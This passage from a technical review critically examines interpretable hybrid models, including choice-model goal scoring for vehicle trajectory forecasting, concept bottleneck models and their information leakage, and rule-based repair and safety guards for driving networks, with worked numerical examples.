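The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability p to k*, the goal nearest to where the car ended up. In the second term, yₜ is the car's true position at time t, and dₗ is the probability density that path l assigns to that position. This term uses only the best-fitting path, l*. The third term is small when the model assigns l* a high probability P. If p is 0.40 and P is 0.50, the first term is 0.92 and the third is 0.69. No term requires a path to end near the goal it was drawn from.

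### Goals help more than the choice model

Ghoul and colleagues tested the model on INTERACTION, a collection of recordings from intersections, roundabouts and motorway merges at 11 locations. The table shows the errors for the best of six paths on the fixed grid. The collision rate counts predicted paths that hit the neighbours' actual paths.

| Model | ADE / FDE, metres | Predicted collisions |
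|---|---|---|
| No goals | 0.23 / 0.69 | 6.1% |
| Network scores the goals | 0.21 / 0.58 | 1.5% |
| Choice model scores the goals | 0.20 / 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Both score the goals | 0.19 / 0.57 | 1.4% |

The hybrid is slightly better on all three measures than the matched baseline, in which only the network scores the goals, so adding the choice model did not reduce accuracy here. The gains are only one or two centimetres and a tenth of a percentage point, though, and no variation between training runs is reported. Using goals at all accounts for 4.6 points of the 4.7-point drop in collisions and 11 cm of the 12 cm drop in final error.

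More surprisingly, a choice model with three coefficients scores goals as well as the network does. Ghoul and colleagues write that the choice model alone gives the worst results, which is true of other versions they tried but not of this one. When the grid stretches with speed, for example, the choice model alone has errors of 0.24 and 0.68 metres, compared with 0.20 and 0.60 for the hybrid. Three of these other versions have a larger average error than the model without goals.

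The choice model may do well on the fixed grid partly because its task is easy. It only has to get a useful goal into the top six of 15, and picking six at random would include the nearest goal 40 per cent of the time. The direction rule also gives the same score to near and far goals in the same direction. If the grid has five directions and three distances, like the pedestrian one, the top six will often be the three goals straight ahead and three slightly to one side. The decoder then receives a range of distances for a car that is going roughly straight, as most cars are. Comparing only the most probable paths would be a harder test of the choice model, but the published results don't include that comparison.

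The hybrid uses no map, and some forecasters that use one were more accurate. On the same dataset, four map-based forecasters had average errors ranging from 0.10 metres for SAN to 0.21 for TNT, compared with 0.19 for the hybrid. SAN's final error was 0.29 metres, about half the hybrid's. The hybrid was more accurate than two older forecasters without maps, MultiPath and DESIRE, whose average errors were 0.30 and 0.32. The accuracy claim therefore holds when the hybrid is compared with its own network, but not with the best forecaster available at the time.

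### A preference for crowded space

Ghoul and colleagues published their coefficients, which Kothari and colleagues did not. These are the values for the fixed grid.

| Coefficient | Choice model alone | With the network | Factor by which it shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | −6.7 | −2.3 | 2.9 |
| Collision | −0.7 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| Occupancy | +1.2 | +0.2 | 6 |

The occupancy coefficient has the wrong sign. In the choice model alone, one more unit of occupancy multiplies the odds of choosing a goal by 3.3, as if drivers preferred crowded space. Ghoul and colleagues acknowledge that they did not expect this and suggest that many vehicles may be heading for the same place. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and other explanations fit equally well. The model has no map, so the positions of other vehicles may indicate where the road is. A place that another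 car occupies now will also often be free three seconds later. Under either of these explanations, the coefficient does not measure drivers' preferences.

All three coefficients move towards zero when the network is added. A change of scale alone can't explain this, because it should make them larger, as in the Swissmetro hybrid, and change them all by the same factor. Rounding could explain why the direction and collision coefficients shrink by different factors, but not why the occupancy coefficient shrinks much more.

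More likely, the direction coefficient shrank from −6.7 to −2.3 because the network absorbed part of the direction rule's effect. The network receives the same positions and headings that the rules use, so it can learn that cars tend to go straight. The direction coefficient is especially unreliable because, as in the pedestrian model, constants in the neural scores could replace any part of the direction rule without changing the forecast. The smaller coefficient therefore doesn't show that drivers care less about keeping direction than the simpler model suggested.

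### Occupied space three seconds later

In a second version, Ghoul and colleagues dropped the collision rule and measured how crowded each goal would be at the end of the forecast. They calculated this from the neighbours' true future positions during training, but when forecasting they assumed that each neighbour would keep its current speed and heading.

The new occupancy coefficient is negative, at −0.3 for the choice model alone and −0.1 with the network. Ghoul and colleagues conclude that vehicles avoid occupied areas. But the coefficient could be negative even if drivers ignored occupied space when choosing where to go, because two cars cannot be in the same place at once and the target car therefore rarely ends up at a goal with another car on it. A neighbour's true position may also depend on what the target car did, for instance if the neighbour gave way to it.

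The test results don't use this future information. On the fixed grid, the second version of the hybrid reduced collisions from 1.4 to 1.2 per cent but increased the average error from 0.19 to 0.21 metres. Its coefficient was still fitted to exact positions, so it may give too much weight to the rough guesses that replace them when the model is used.

### WayDCM and the position at eight seconds

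In *Interpretable Long Term Waypoint-Based Trajectory Prediction Model*, Ghoul, Yahiaoui and Nashashibi (December 2023) added a destination to the choice model. Their hybrid, WayDCM, still predicts three seconds ahead, but it also receives a waypoint that the car will reach later. Two new terms measure each goal's distance from the waypoint and the difference between their directions. The team tested WayDCM on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recordings from US cities.

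| Model | ADE / FDE, best of six, metres |
|---|---|
| No goals | 0.314 / 0.758 |
| Earlier hybrid (TrajDCM) | 0.306 / 0.720 |
| WayDCM, direction of waypoint only | 0.278 / 0.626 |
| WayDCM, direction and distance | 0.272 / 0.604 |
| MultiPath++, a neural forecaster with a map | 0.269 / 0.495 |

Adding the waypoint reduces the earlier hybrid's average error by 11 per cent and its final error by 16 per cent. But the waypoint is the car's true position eight seconds after the forecast begins, so it is future information, like the destinations in some pedestrian models. Even a known route doesn't show exactly where a car will be in eight seconds, though Ghoul and colleagues compare the waypoint to one from a satellite navigation system. The model could not enter Waymo's public ranking because the test data do not include that position. Even with the waypoint, the model's final error is 22 per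 cent larger than that of MultiPath++, which did not have it.

The comparison also leaves out a network that receives the waypoint without a choice model, so the interpretable part may not have contributed to the improvement. The earlier hybrid has no matched baseline on these data either, because the model without goals lacks both the grid and the rules.

All the coefficients are now negative, as Ghoul and colleagues expected. In the full model they are −20.86 for distance to the waypoint, −10.83 for its direction, −2.64 for keeping direction, −0.06 for occupancy and −0.05 for collisions. The researchers conclude that distance to the waypoint matters most. However, the variable for keeping direction is defined in degrees, so without rescaling, a goal 20 degrees off course would lose 53 points and have practically no chance of being chosen. The variables were presumably rescaled before fitting,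 and without the scales and standard errors, the sizes of the coefficients don't show which rule matters most.

Ghoul and colleagues suggest that occupancy and collisions have little effect because the data contain few interactions of that kind, yet they describe the dataset as selected for interesting interactions. The network may have learned these effects instead, as it seems to have done on INTERACTION. Fitting the choice model to the Waymo data without the network would have helped to settle this.

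### Newer models with readable intentions

*Goal-based Neural Physics Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Model* (2024) also predicts a goal first, but it uses a neural network for this step and makes the path stage interpretable instead. A social force model draws the path, and networks set the strength of its attractive and repulsive forces. An engineer can therefore see which forces bend a path, but not why the network predicted that end point.

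*INTENT* (Tang and Ma, 2025) sorts movements into four intentions: straight, left, right and static. For each intention, a separate small network predicts a position, and the forecast is the average of these positions, weighted by the probabilities of the intentions. If a car is equally likely to turn left or right, and the two networks place it five metres to either side, the forecast puts it in the middle, where it will almost certainly not be. The probabilities are readable and useful in this case, but the path is not. On KITTI, a dataset of vehicle paths, INTENT's average error over four seconds was 1.46 metres, compared with 1.54 for a simple linear model. Its advantage was larger at the end of the path, where the errors were 3.85 and 4.73 metres.

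Language models can also supply readable descriptions. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to identify each vehicle's turn signals, brake lights and likely intention from camera images. A person can check at least the lights against the same images. In *SAM-LLM*, Cao, Shi and Xu (2025) train a language model to output the physical parameters of a lane-change equation instead of a list of positions. It recognises the intended manoeuvre in 98.73 per cent of cases, about as often as language models that output positions, but this figure doesn't measure how far the predicted path is from the true one.

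*NOVA* (2026) uses a multinomial logit to model lane changes as a choice between moving left, staying and moving right. Symbolic regression searches for formulas for the utilities. The utility of staying is fixed at zero, so each of the other two is the log-odds of that move relative to staying. The data contain 18,380 lane-change decisions. None of the 502 drivers in the test set appear in the training set, so the results are not inflated by testing on people the model was trained on, as many of the Swissmetro results were. The model predicts only which of the three manoeuvres the driver chooses, not the car's exact position.

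### Vehicle forecasting accuracy in late 2026

On Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, models predict six possible paths for a vehicle over the next six seconds. The table compares four neural forecasters with a model that has a readable intermediate step.

| Model | Best of six, ADE / FDE, metres | Most probable path, FDE, metres |
|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 0.61 / 1.17 | 3.74 |
| MoCAR | 0.62 / 1.17 | 4.08 |
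| DONUT | 0.63 / 1.16 | 4.06 |
| QCNet | 0.65 / 1.29 | 4.30 |
| Recall to Predict | 0.69 / 1.33 | 4.37 |

The readable part of the last model is a bank of 4,096 recorded paths. In *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026), a network retrieves six of these paths for each scene, and a decoder then adjusts them. An engineer can look at the six paths before they are adjusted, but can't see why the network picked them. The model's errors on Argoverse 2 are about 13 per cent larger than DeMo's, although the paper concludes that state-of-the-art forecasting is possible "without sacrificing human-interpretable reasoning". On Waymo data, the model's distance errors are competitive, but its mean average precision is lower. The best version scores 0.337, compared with 0.435 for MTR++, an earlier neural model. Mean average precision also depends on the confidence given to each path,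 and the paper attributes the lower score mainly to poorly calibrated confidence.

Adding readable rules to an accurate forecaster has so far made little difference for cars. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic rules to adjust the probabilities of paths predicted by three existing forecasters, including DeMo and QCNet. This improved the forecasts for cars by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent on a measure that combines the average error with the path's probability.

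For every model in the table, the most probable path ends more than three times as far from the true endpoint as the best of six paths. The averages also obscure larger errors on difficult manoeuvres. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) reports a final error of 1.99 metres for cases with a turn of at least 45 degrees, compared with 1.07 for the rest. Models with similar scores on one dataset can also perform differently on another. When Xu and colleagues applied models trained on Argoverse 2 to the older Argoverse 1 without retraining, MoCAR's final error was 1.24 metres and DeMo's was 2.03.

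The INTERACTION results from 2023 are hard to place on this scale because they cover three seconds instead of six. INTERACTION's multi-agent ranking, which *ProgD* (2025) uses, also scores forecasts for all interacting vehicles together. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) notes that joint forecasting is harder because one set of forecasts has to be right for everyone in the scene.

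Even joint distance errors don't always measure what matters to a planner. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) compares a neural forecaster with a model that assumes constant velocity. Over six seconds, the neural model's most likely forecast had an average error of 3.88 metres, compared with 3.64 for the constant-velocity model. The neural model's error fell to 2.86 metres when only the best of five joint forecasts counted. But it did worse than the constant-velocity model on a separate test of whether the forecasts covered the ways the road users might interact, such as who goes first.

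### What a safety engineer could check

With the 2023 goal model, an engineer can see how much each rule and the network contributed to each goal's score. In one published scene, the network's scores favoured the wrong goal, and the collision rule helped correct them. The engineer could test whether the rule matters beyond a few selected scenes by setting the collision coefficient to zero, rerunning the model on many recordings and counting how often its six goals change.

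Checking the signs of the coefficients is also useful, since the positive occupancy coefficient revealed a problem that the distance errors did not. It would be sensible to add lane information, refit the model and see whether the sign changes. Ghoul and colleagues plan to add this information, though their stated reason is to make the forecasts fit the road better.

The engineer could not rely on the chosen goal to explain the final path. In WayDCM, the grid extends to one and a half times the distance the car would cover at its current speed. If the fixed grid follows the same rule, its furthest goals are about 26 metres away. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in three seconds, so the decoder would have to place it far beyond any goal. The decoder can therefore stray far from the goals. Making the collision coefficient more negative could remove a dangerous goal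 from the top six, but the decoder could still draw a path through an oncoming car.

The probabilities of the six paths also come from the decoder, not from the readable scores. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that training only the best path can make such probabilities uninformative. A model with many paths may split one likely manoeuvre, such as a right turn, into several similar paths that each get a low probability. In one test, they reduced a network's 64 paths to five. Choosing the five most probable paths gave a final error of 8.29 metres, while merging nearby paths gave 3.05 metres.

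Ghoul and colleagues train the model to produce only six paths, which should make this problem less severe. Wu and colleagues recommend training for the number of paths needed. An engineer would still have to test the probabilities on new recordings, because a car's planner may use them to decide whether to brake. One test is to check that paths given a probability of 0.7 are the closest about 70 per cent of the time. The rule coefficients don't help with this testing.

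## Named concepts and logical rules as the readable layer

In the vehicle hybrids, an engineer could read the goals' scores, but the decoder could produce a path that didn't follow them. A concept bottleneck prevents this. One network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur. A second, usually simpler model predicts the outcome from that list alone. Logical rules, another kind of readable layer, can exclude predictions that make no sense, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once, but they don't describe how a model reaches a prediction.

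### Predicting through a list of concepts

Early concept models fell out of use when ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They write the prediction as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f turns those scores into an outcome. Training needs examples that people have labelled with both the true concepts c and the true outcome y. The model can be trained in three ways, using a loss L_C for the concepts and a loss L_Y for the outcome.

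Separate: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint: g and f together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)]

In separate training, f learns from the true concepts, although it must later use predicted ones. Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training also lets the outcome influence the concept scores, and λ sets how closely those scores must follow the concept labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

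Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3 by adding up three weighted concepts.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Severity | | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A radiologist notices that the supposed bone spurs are a flaw in the image and sets their value to zero. The predicted severity falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and anybody can check the calculation. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It changes the model's description of the patient, so it does not show how removing a real bone spur would affect the disease.

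### The accuracy comparison of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. One of their baselines was the same network trained without the concept loss.

| Model | X-ray grading error (RMSE) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
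| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network, no concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts contain nearly all the information needed to predict it. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the matched baseline's, and the separate model's was 6.5 points higher.

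The last row is arguably a fairer comparison, because that network also learned from the concept labels but did not have to predict the outcome through them. The joint model's deficit on birds grows to 3.7 points against this network, and its advantage on x-rays is within the variation between training runs. Some of the bottleneck's success on x-rays may therefore come from the additional labels.

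The sequential bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the x-ray data to match the accuracy of the ordinary network trained on all of it. In another test, the researchers trained the models on images in which each bird species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 per cent. The bottleneck did better because concepts such as wing colour occur in many species, and so appeared against many backgrounds during training.

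Replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concepts slightly increased the error, so the scores in that model evidently didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

### How a concept score carries hidden information

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose several patients all have bone spurs, and the network gives them a spur score of 0.9 if their disease looks severe and 0.6 if it looks mild. Both scores count as "spurs present", so the measured concept accuracy is perfect, but the final model can still use the size of the score to separate the two groups. If a radiologist confirms that a patient with mild disease has spurs and sets the score to 1, the prediction moves towards severe disease, even though the radiologist only agreed with the model.

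As in the choice models, the network takes over part of the readable layer's role, but here it does so within the readable scores themselves. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Training may therefore encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly overwrite them.

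They measure this leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted score, c is the true label, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If knowing the true label removes 30 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome and knowing the predicted score removes 50 per cent, the leakage is 0.2. A second measure does the same for information about other concepts.

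Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy on artificial datasets. The last column shows how far each model, once all its concepts are correct, falls short of a final model trained on the true concepts.

| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, scores from 0 to 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
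| TabularToy, unlimited scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| dSprites, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3dshapes, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

The usual accuracy figures don't help in choosing between the models in a pair, yet one of them becomes much worse when a person gives it correct information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found, on image datasets including the bird photographs, that correcting several concepts can increase the error. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still have leakage, although a poor response is a sure sign of it.

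Increasing λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and at values above about 10 the model may fail to learn the outcome properly. A stricter remedy is to train the two parts separately and round every score to yes or no before the final model receives it, which removes any extra information carried by the score's exact value. However, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start out much less accurate than its own leakage-reducing design and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts.

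### How much an incomplete list costs

Recent results show that the accuracy gap depends mainly on the list of concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested several designs on the bird photographs and on 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. They then removed most of the concepts and retrained the models. The table shows the share of species identified correctly, before any corrections.

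| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| A vector for each concept (CEM) | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Concepts and 20 unnamed variables | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The strict bottleneck comes within about a point of the ordinary network's accuracy with a full list of concepts, but loses 17 points on birds and 24 on animals with a short one. The full lists identify every species in these datasets exactly when the concept values are correct, and few practical problems come with a list that good.

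The short concept lists lose accuracy for different reasons on animals and birds. A simple classifier given the nine true animal concepts is right 76.2 per cent of the time, so even perfect detection would leave a large gap. With the 22 true bird concepts, accuracy is 84.9 per cent, far above the ordinary network's, so most of the loss on birds must come from mistakes in detecting the concepts, with fewer other concepts to compensate for each mistake.

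The last two models recover the lost accuracy by carrying more information than the named concepts alone. CEM represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. The other model has a residual path that takes unnamed information around the concepts to the final layer. The residual model's 3.4-point lead over the ordinary network on the short bird list may not mean much, because the ordinary network's accuracy fell by almost four points. Removing concepts should not affect a network that doesn't use them, so something else in the setup probably changed.

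These measurements are more useful than the charts that often illustrate the subject. A chart in Kolli (2025), *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains*, places hybrids between symbolic and neural models in both accuracy and interpretability. Kolli drew it from synthetic data, so it illustrates the expected trade-off but is not evidence for it. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments, a strict concept layer lowers accuracy by 0 to 24 points.

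### Widening the path around the concepts

Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that correcting the bone spur score may have little effect if the final layer can learn about spurs in another way. Marcou and colleagues tested this by changing the number of unnamed variables on the short bird list. The model still responded to corrections with 20 unnamed variables, but with 500 and ordinary training, its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected, even though it detected the concepts about as well as before.

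They prevented this by adding a loss. During training, they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalised the model if it still got the outcome wrong, which encouraged the final layer to use the concepts. With this loss, the models with 20 and 500 unnamed variables responded strongly and similarly, and the smaller one reached more than 90 per cent accuracy when all 22 concepts were correct.

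Their design also updates the unnamed variables when somebody corrects a concept. It treats all the scores as draws from a joint normal distribution, so that for a single concept

new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance) × (corrected score − predicted score)

Suppose a concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the residual. If a person changes the score from −1 to 2, a residual of 0.5 becomes 2.3. The update only works if the model has learned a covariance between the concept and the residual. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the learned covariance may be too small to matter, even when the two rise and fall together across images.

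*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs other information to be accurate, and that leakage is harmless if corrections still work. A model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed variables, trained with the additional loss, was right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for a strict bottleneck. The five largest weights for each species were also nearly the same in the two models, with an average overlap of 4.3 out of five, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks that differed only in their random seeds.

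This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts sensibly, but not that they explain its predictions, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck can't fully explain the outcome either when concepts are missing. That is true of the real-world outcome, but the strict bottleneck's concepts do fully account for its own prediction, even a wrong one, and someone checking a forecast may need that account.

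Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that a network's response to corrections is weak evidence that its neurons represent the concepts. An ordinary network, trained with the additional loss but never taught to predict the concepts, also became more accurate when the researcher overwrote some of its neurons with true concept values, even though those neurons matched the concepts only loosely (average AUC of 0.81).

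### Measuring reliance on the unnamed path

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a more direct test. They run the model once normally and once with the residual path switched off, which means replacing its values with ones that don't depend on the input. The score is the share of predictions that stay the same, so 600 unchanged predictions out of 1,000 give a score of 60 per cent. For a sample of that size, the bound they use puts the true figure within about four points of the score with 95 per cent confidence, although their own example gives two.

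Models that they trained only for accuracy had low scores, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything necessary for the task. To change this, they added a penalty on the difference between the two sets of predictions:

Loss = usual loss + β · (difference with and without the residual path)

In one test, a model used named features such as grey hair to predict whether a face looked young. The most accurate version with the penalty was right 84.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84.94 per cent for the most accurate version without it. Many of the largest weights in the version without the penalty belonged to unnamed neurons, whereas the large weights in the version with it belonged to named features. The model had therefore been relying on unnamed neurons for information that the named features could supply almost as well.

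The penalty sometimes lowers accuracy more than this. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the outcome, but no weighted sum of them can represent the rule. A model with a linear final layer has to compute the combination elsewhere and send it through the residual path. In a test that required adding two handwritten digits, models with this limitation were accurate only when they depended entirely on the residual path. Those that did not depend on it were very inaccurate. Making the final layer easier to interpret can therefore shift more of the computation to the residual path, which cannot be interpreted.

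A model that depends on its concepts should lose substantial accuracy when it is given false ones, and *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses this as a test. CEM lost less accuracy from false concepts than the paper's own design did, and on birds it gained less from true ones than an ordinary bottleneck did. Both results suggest that CEM gets part of its information from outside the concepts.

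Espinosa Zarlenga compares concept models with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find recognisable features inside trained language models. Both try to confine a concept to a known place, where a person can change it. The comparison is about this shared aim and doesn't test the same language model with and without a concept layer, so it gives no estimate of how much the layer would reduce accuracy.

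### Corrections from people

Most of these experiments take corrections from the labels in the dataset, which makes the models look better than they are. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. A correction therefore reveals what is typical of the species, which almost reveals the species itself. They corrected only concepts visible in the photograph, but they still call the results optimistic.

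*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with less reliable ones on artificial pictures of robots. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck, which was 83.9 per cent without corrections.

| Source of corrections | At most one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Expert | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 87.5% |

Expert corrections provide about half the gain that perfect corrections do. The benchmark also includes a design that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For two concepts that were hard to see in the pictures, the model had never learned to tell presence from absence. Each concept's two vectors were almost identical, so correcting it had almost no effect.

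People may also not make the corrections. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a study in which participants could edit a model's concepts. The fitted odds imply that a typical participant changed something in about 12 per cent of trials where the model had detected the concepts wrongly, and in under 3 per cent where it had detected them correctly. Excluding participants who never edited anything, the figures are about 35 and 10 per cent. Participants did notice errors to some extent, but left most of them uncorrected.

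### Traffic rules as a penalty

Logical rules don't need a complete list of concepts, because each rule covers only part of the problem. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 written rules to a set of 22 driving videos. In each frame, a network draws boxes around road users and traffic lights, and chooses from 41 labels to describe what each one is, what it is doing and where it is. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) quotes two of the rules: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. Together, the 243 rules allow about five million of the two trillion possible combinations of labels.

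The researchers kept only rules that every human label obeyed. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", since people often don't. They also dropped a rule against moving both towards and away from the camera car at once, because some labels were wrong.

They then trained six video networks without the rules. Over 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever threshold was used to turn scores into labels. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives the figure as at least 89 per cent. All six networks sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green. But missing labels, rather than contradictions like this, may account for many of the violations. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, because every box must contain something and nearly everything must have a location, and the typical prediction also broke about two.

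One way to use the rules is to add a penalty to the training loss:

α · Σ (1 − t(r))

where t(r) measures how nearly a prediction satisfies rule r, from 0 to 1. Suppose a network gives red a score of 0.7 and green 0.6. One version of t treats the scores like independent probabilities, so the rule "not both" is satisfied to the degree 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the penalty is 0.42α. Another, named after the logician Łukasiewicz, adds up the scores for "not red" and "not green" to get 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, for a penalty of 0.3α. Lowering either score reduces both penalties.

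On the driving videos, Giunchiglia and colleagues found that the penalty usually improved accuracy but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke the rules. For penalties, then, the results don't support the claim in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) that building rules into a network gives people confidence that it will consistently follow them.

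### Repairing a forbidden prediction

To guarantee that the rules hold, Giunchiglia and colleagues added a final step that replaces any forbidden prediction with an allowed one. With a threshold of 0.5, the network labels the traffic light in the example both red and green, so this step has to remove one label. Removing either takes one change, so counting changes doesn't determine which to remove. A better method gives each change a penalty. For removing a predicted label, the penalty is the label's score multiplied by how reliably the network detects that label.

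| Label | Score | Reliability | Cost of removing it | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Green | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.499 |

The repair removes green because that has the lower penalty, and sets green's score just below the threshold. If the light is green, the repaired prediction obeys the rule but is still wrong. The prediction is guaranteed to obey the rule only at the threshold used for the repair. A planner that accepts every label scoring above 0.4 would again get a light that is both red and green.

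Finding the lowest-penalty repair can in theory take extremely long, because it is a version of a logic problem known to be hard. But with these 243 rules, a standard solver took about a millisecond.

The next table shows the effect on accuracy, measured by mean average precision (higher is better). The penalty is the Łukasiewicz version. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

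| Version | Average of six networks | Best network | Can break rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57 | 30.78 | Yes |
| Penalty | 30.25 | 31.78 | Yes |
| Repair with fewest changes | 29.30 | 30.56 | No |
| Repair with lowest cost | 29.64 | 30.78 | No |
| Penalty and lowest-cost repair | 30.35 | 31.81 | No |

Enforcing the rules therefore reduces accuracy very little if the repair takes reliability into account. Giunchiglia and colleagues say that rules can always improve a network, but they tried nine versions of each network and reported the best settings. When boxes had to overlap by three quarters, the combination in the last row made three of the six networks worse. There is much stronger evidence that the method guarantees the rules are followed than that it improves accuracy.

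### A guard on the final command

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar layer to a trained driving network. The layer leaves the network unchanged and checks each command before it reaches the vehicle. Its five rules cover obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. Each rule limits either steering or braking and acceleration, and the layer replaces a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one.

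For a red light, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

Suppose the car is 12 metres from the line, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and is travelling at 12 metres per second. The highest speed from which it could stop before the line is 9.8 metres per second. The guard divides the excess of 2.2 by a fixed speed, say 5, and makes the result negative to get a limit of −0.44, on a scale from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.3, the guard lowers it to −0.44 and does not change the steering.

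In simulated driving tests with rare and difficult situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15 per cent and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent, with no change in the overall driving score. The comparison uses the same network with and without the guard, so the gain comes from the rules. The guard still depends largely on what the network detects in the scene. If the network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule cannot trigger, although a separate radar check may detect an obstacle in the car's path.

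An engineer can see which rule made the guard brake, but when the guard leaves a command unchanged, the rules show only that the command was allowed, not why the network chose it. Hard rules therefore limit every prediction but explain few of them, much like the masks and sign limits in choice models. A concept layer offers an explanation for every prediction, but an incomplete list of concepts limits how good that explanation can be.

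### Decision trees that recognise a driver's goal

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) makes the whole prediction with rules and has no neural part. It uses decision trees to estimate which exit a driver is heading for at a junction. The trees test named features, including whether the car is in the correct lane for an exit, its speed and acceleration, and its distance from the car in front and from oncoming traffic.

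Each possible goal has its own tree. The tree starts at 0.5 and multiplies this value by a weight after each answer. The model then multiplies the result by how common the goal was in the training data, and rescales the results for all goals to sum to one. In this example, the car is in the lane for going straight on and is slowing down.

| Goal | Answers and weights | Tree value | How common | Product | Probability |
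|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Correct lane: × 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Turn left | Wrong lane: × 0.5, slowing: × 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

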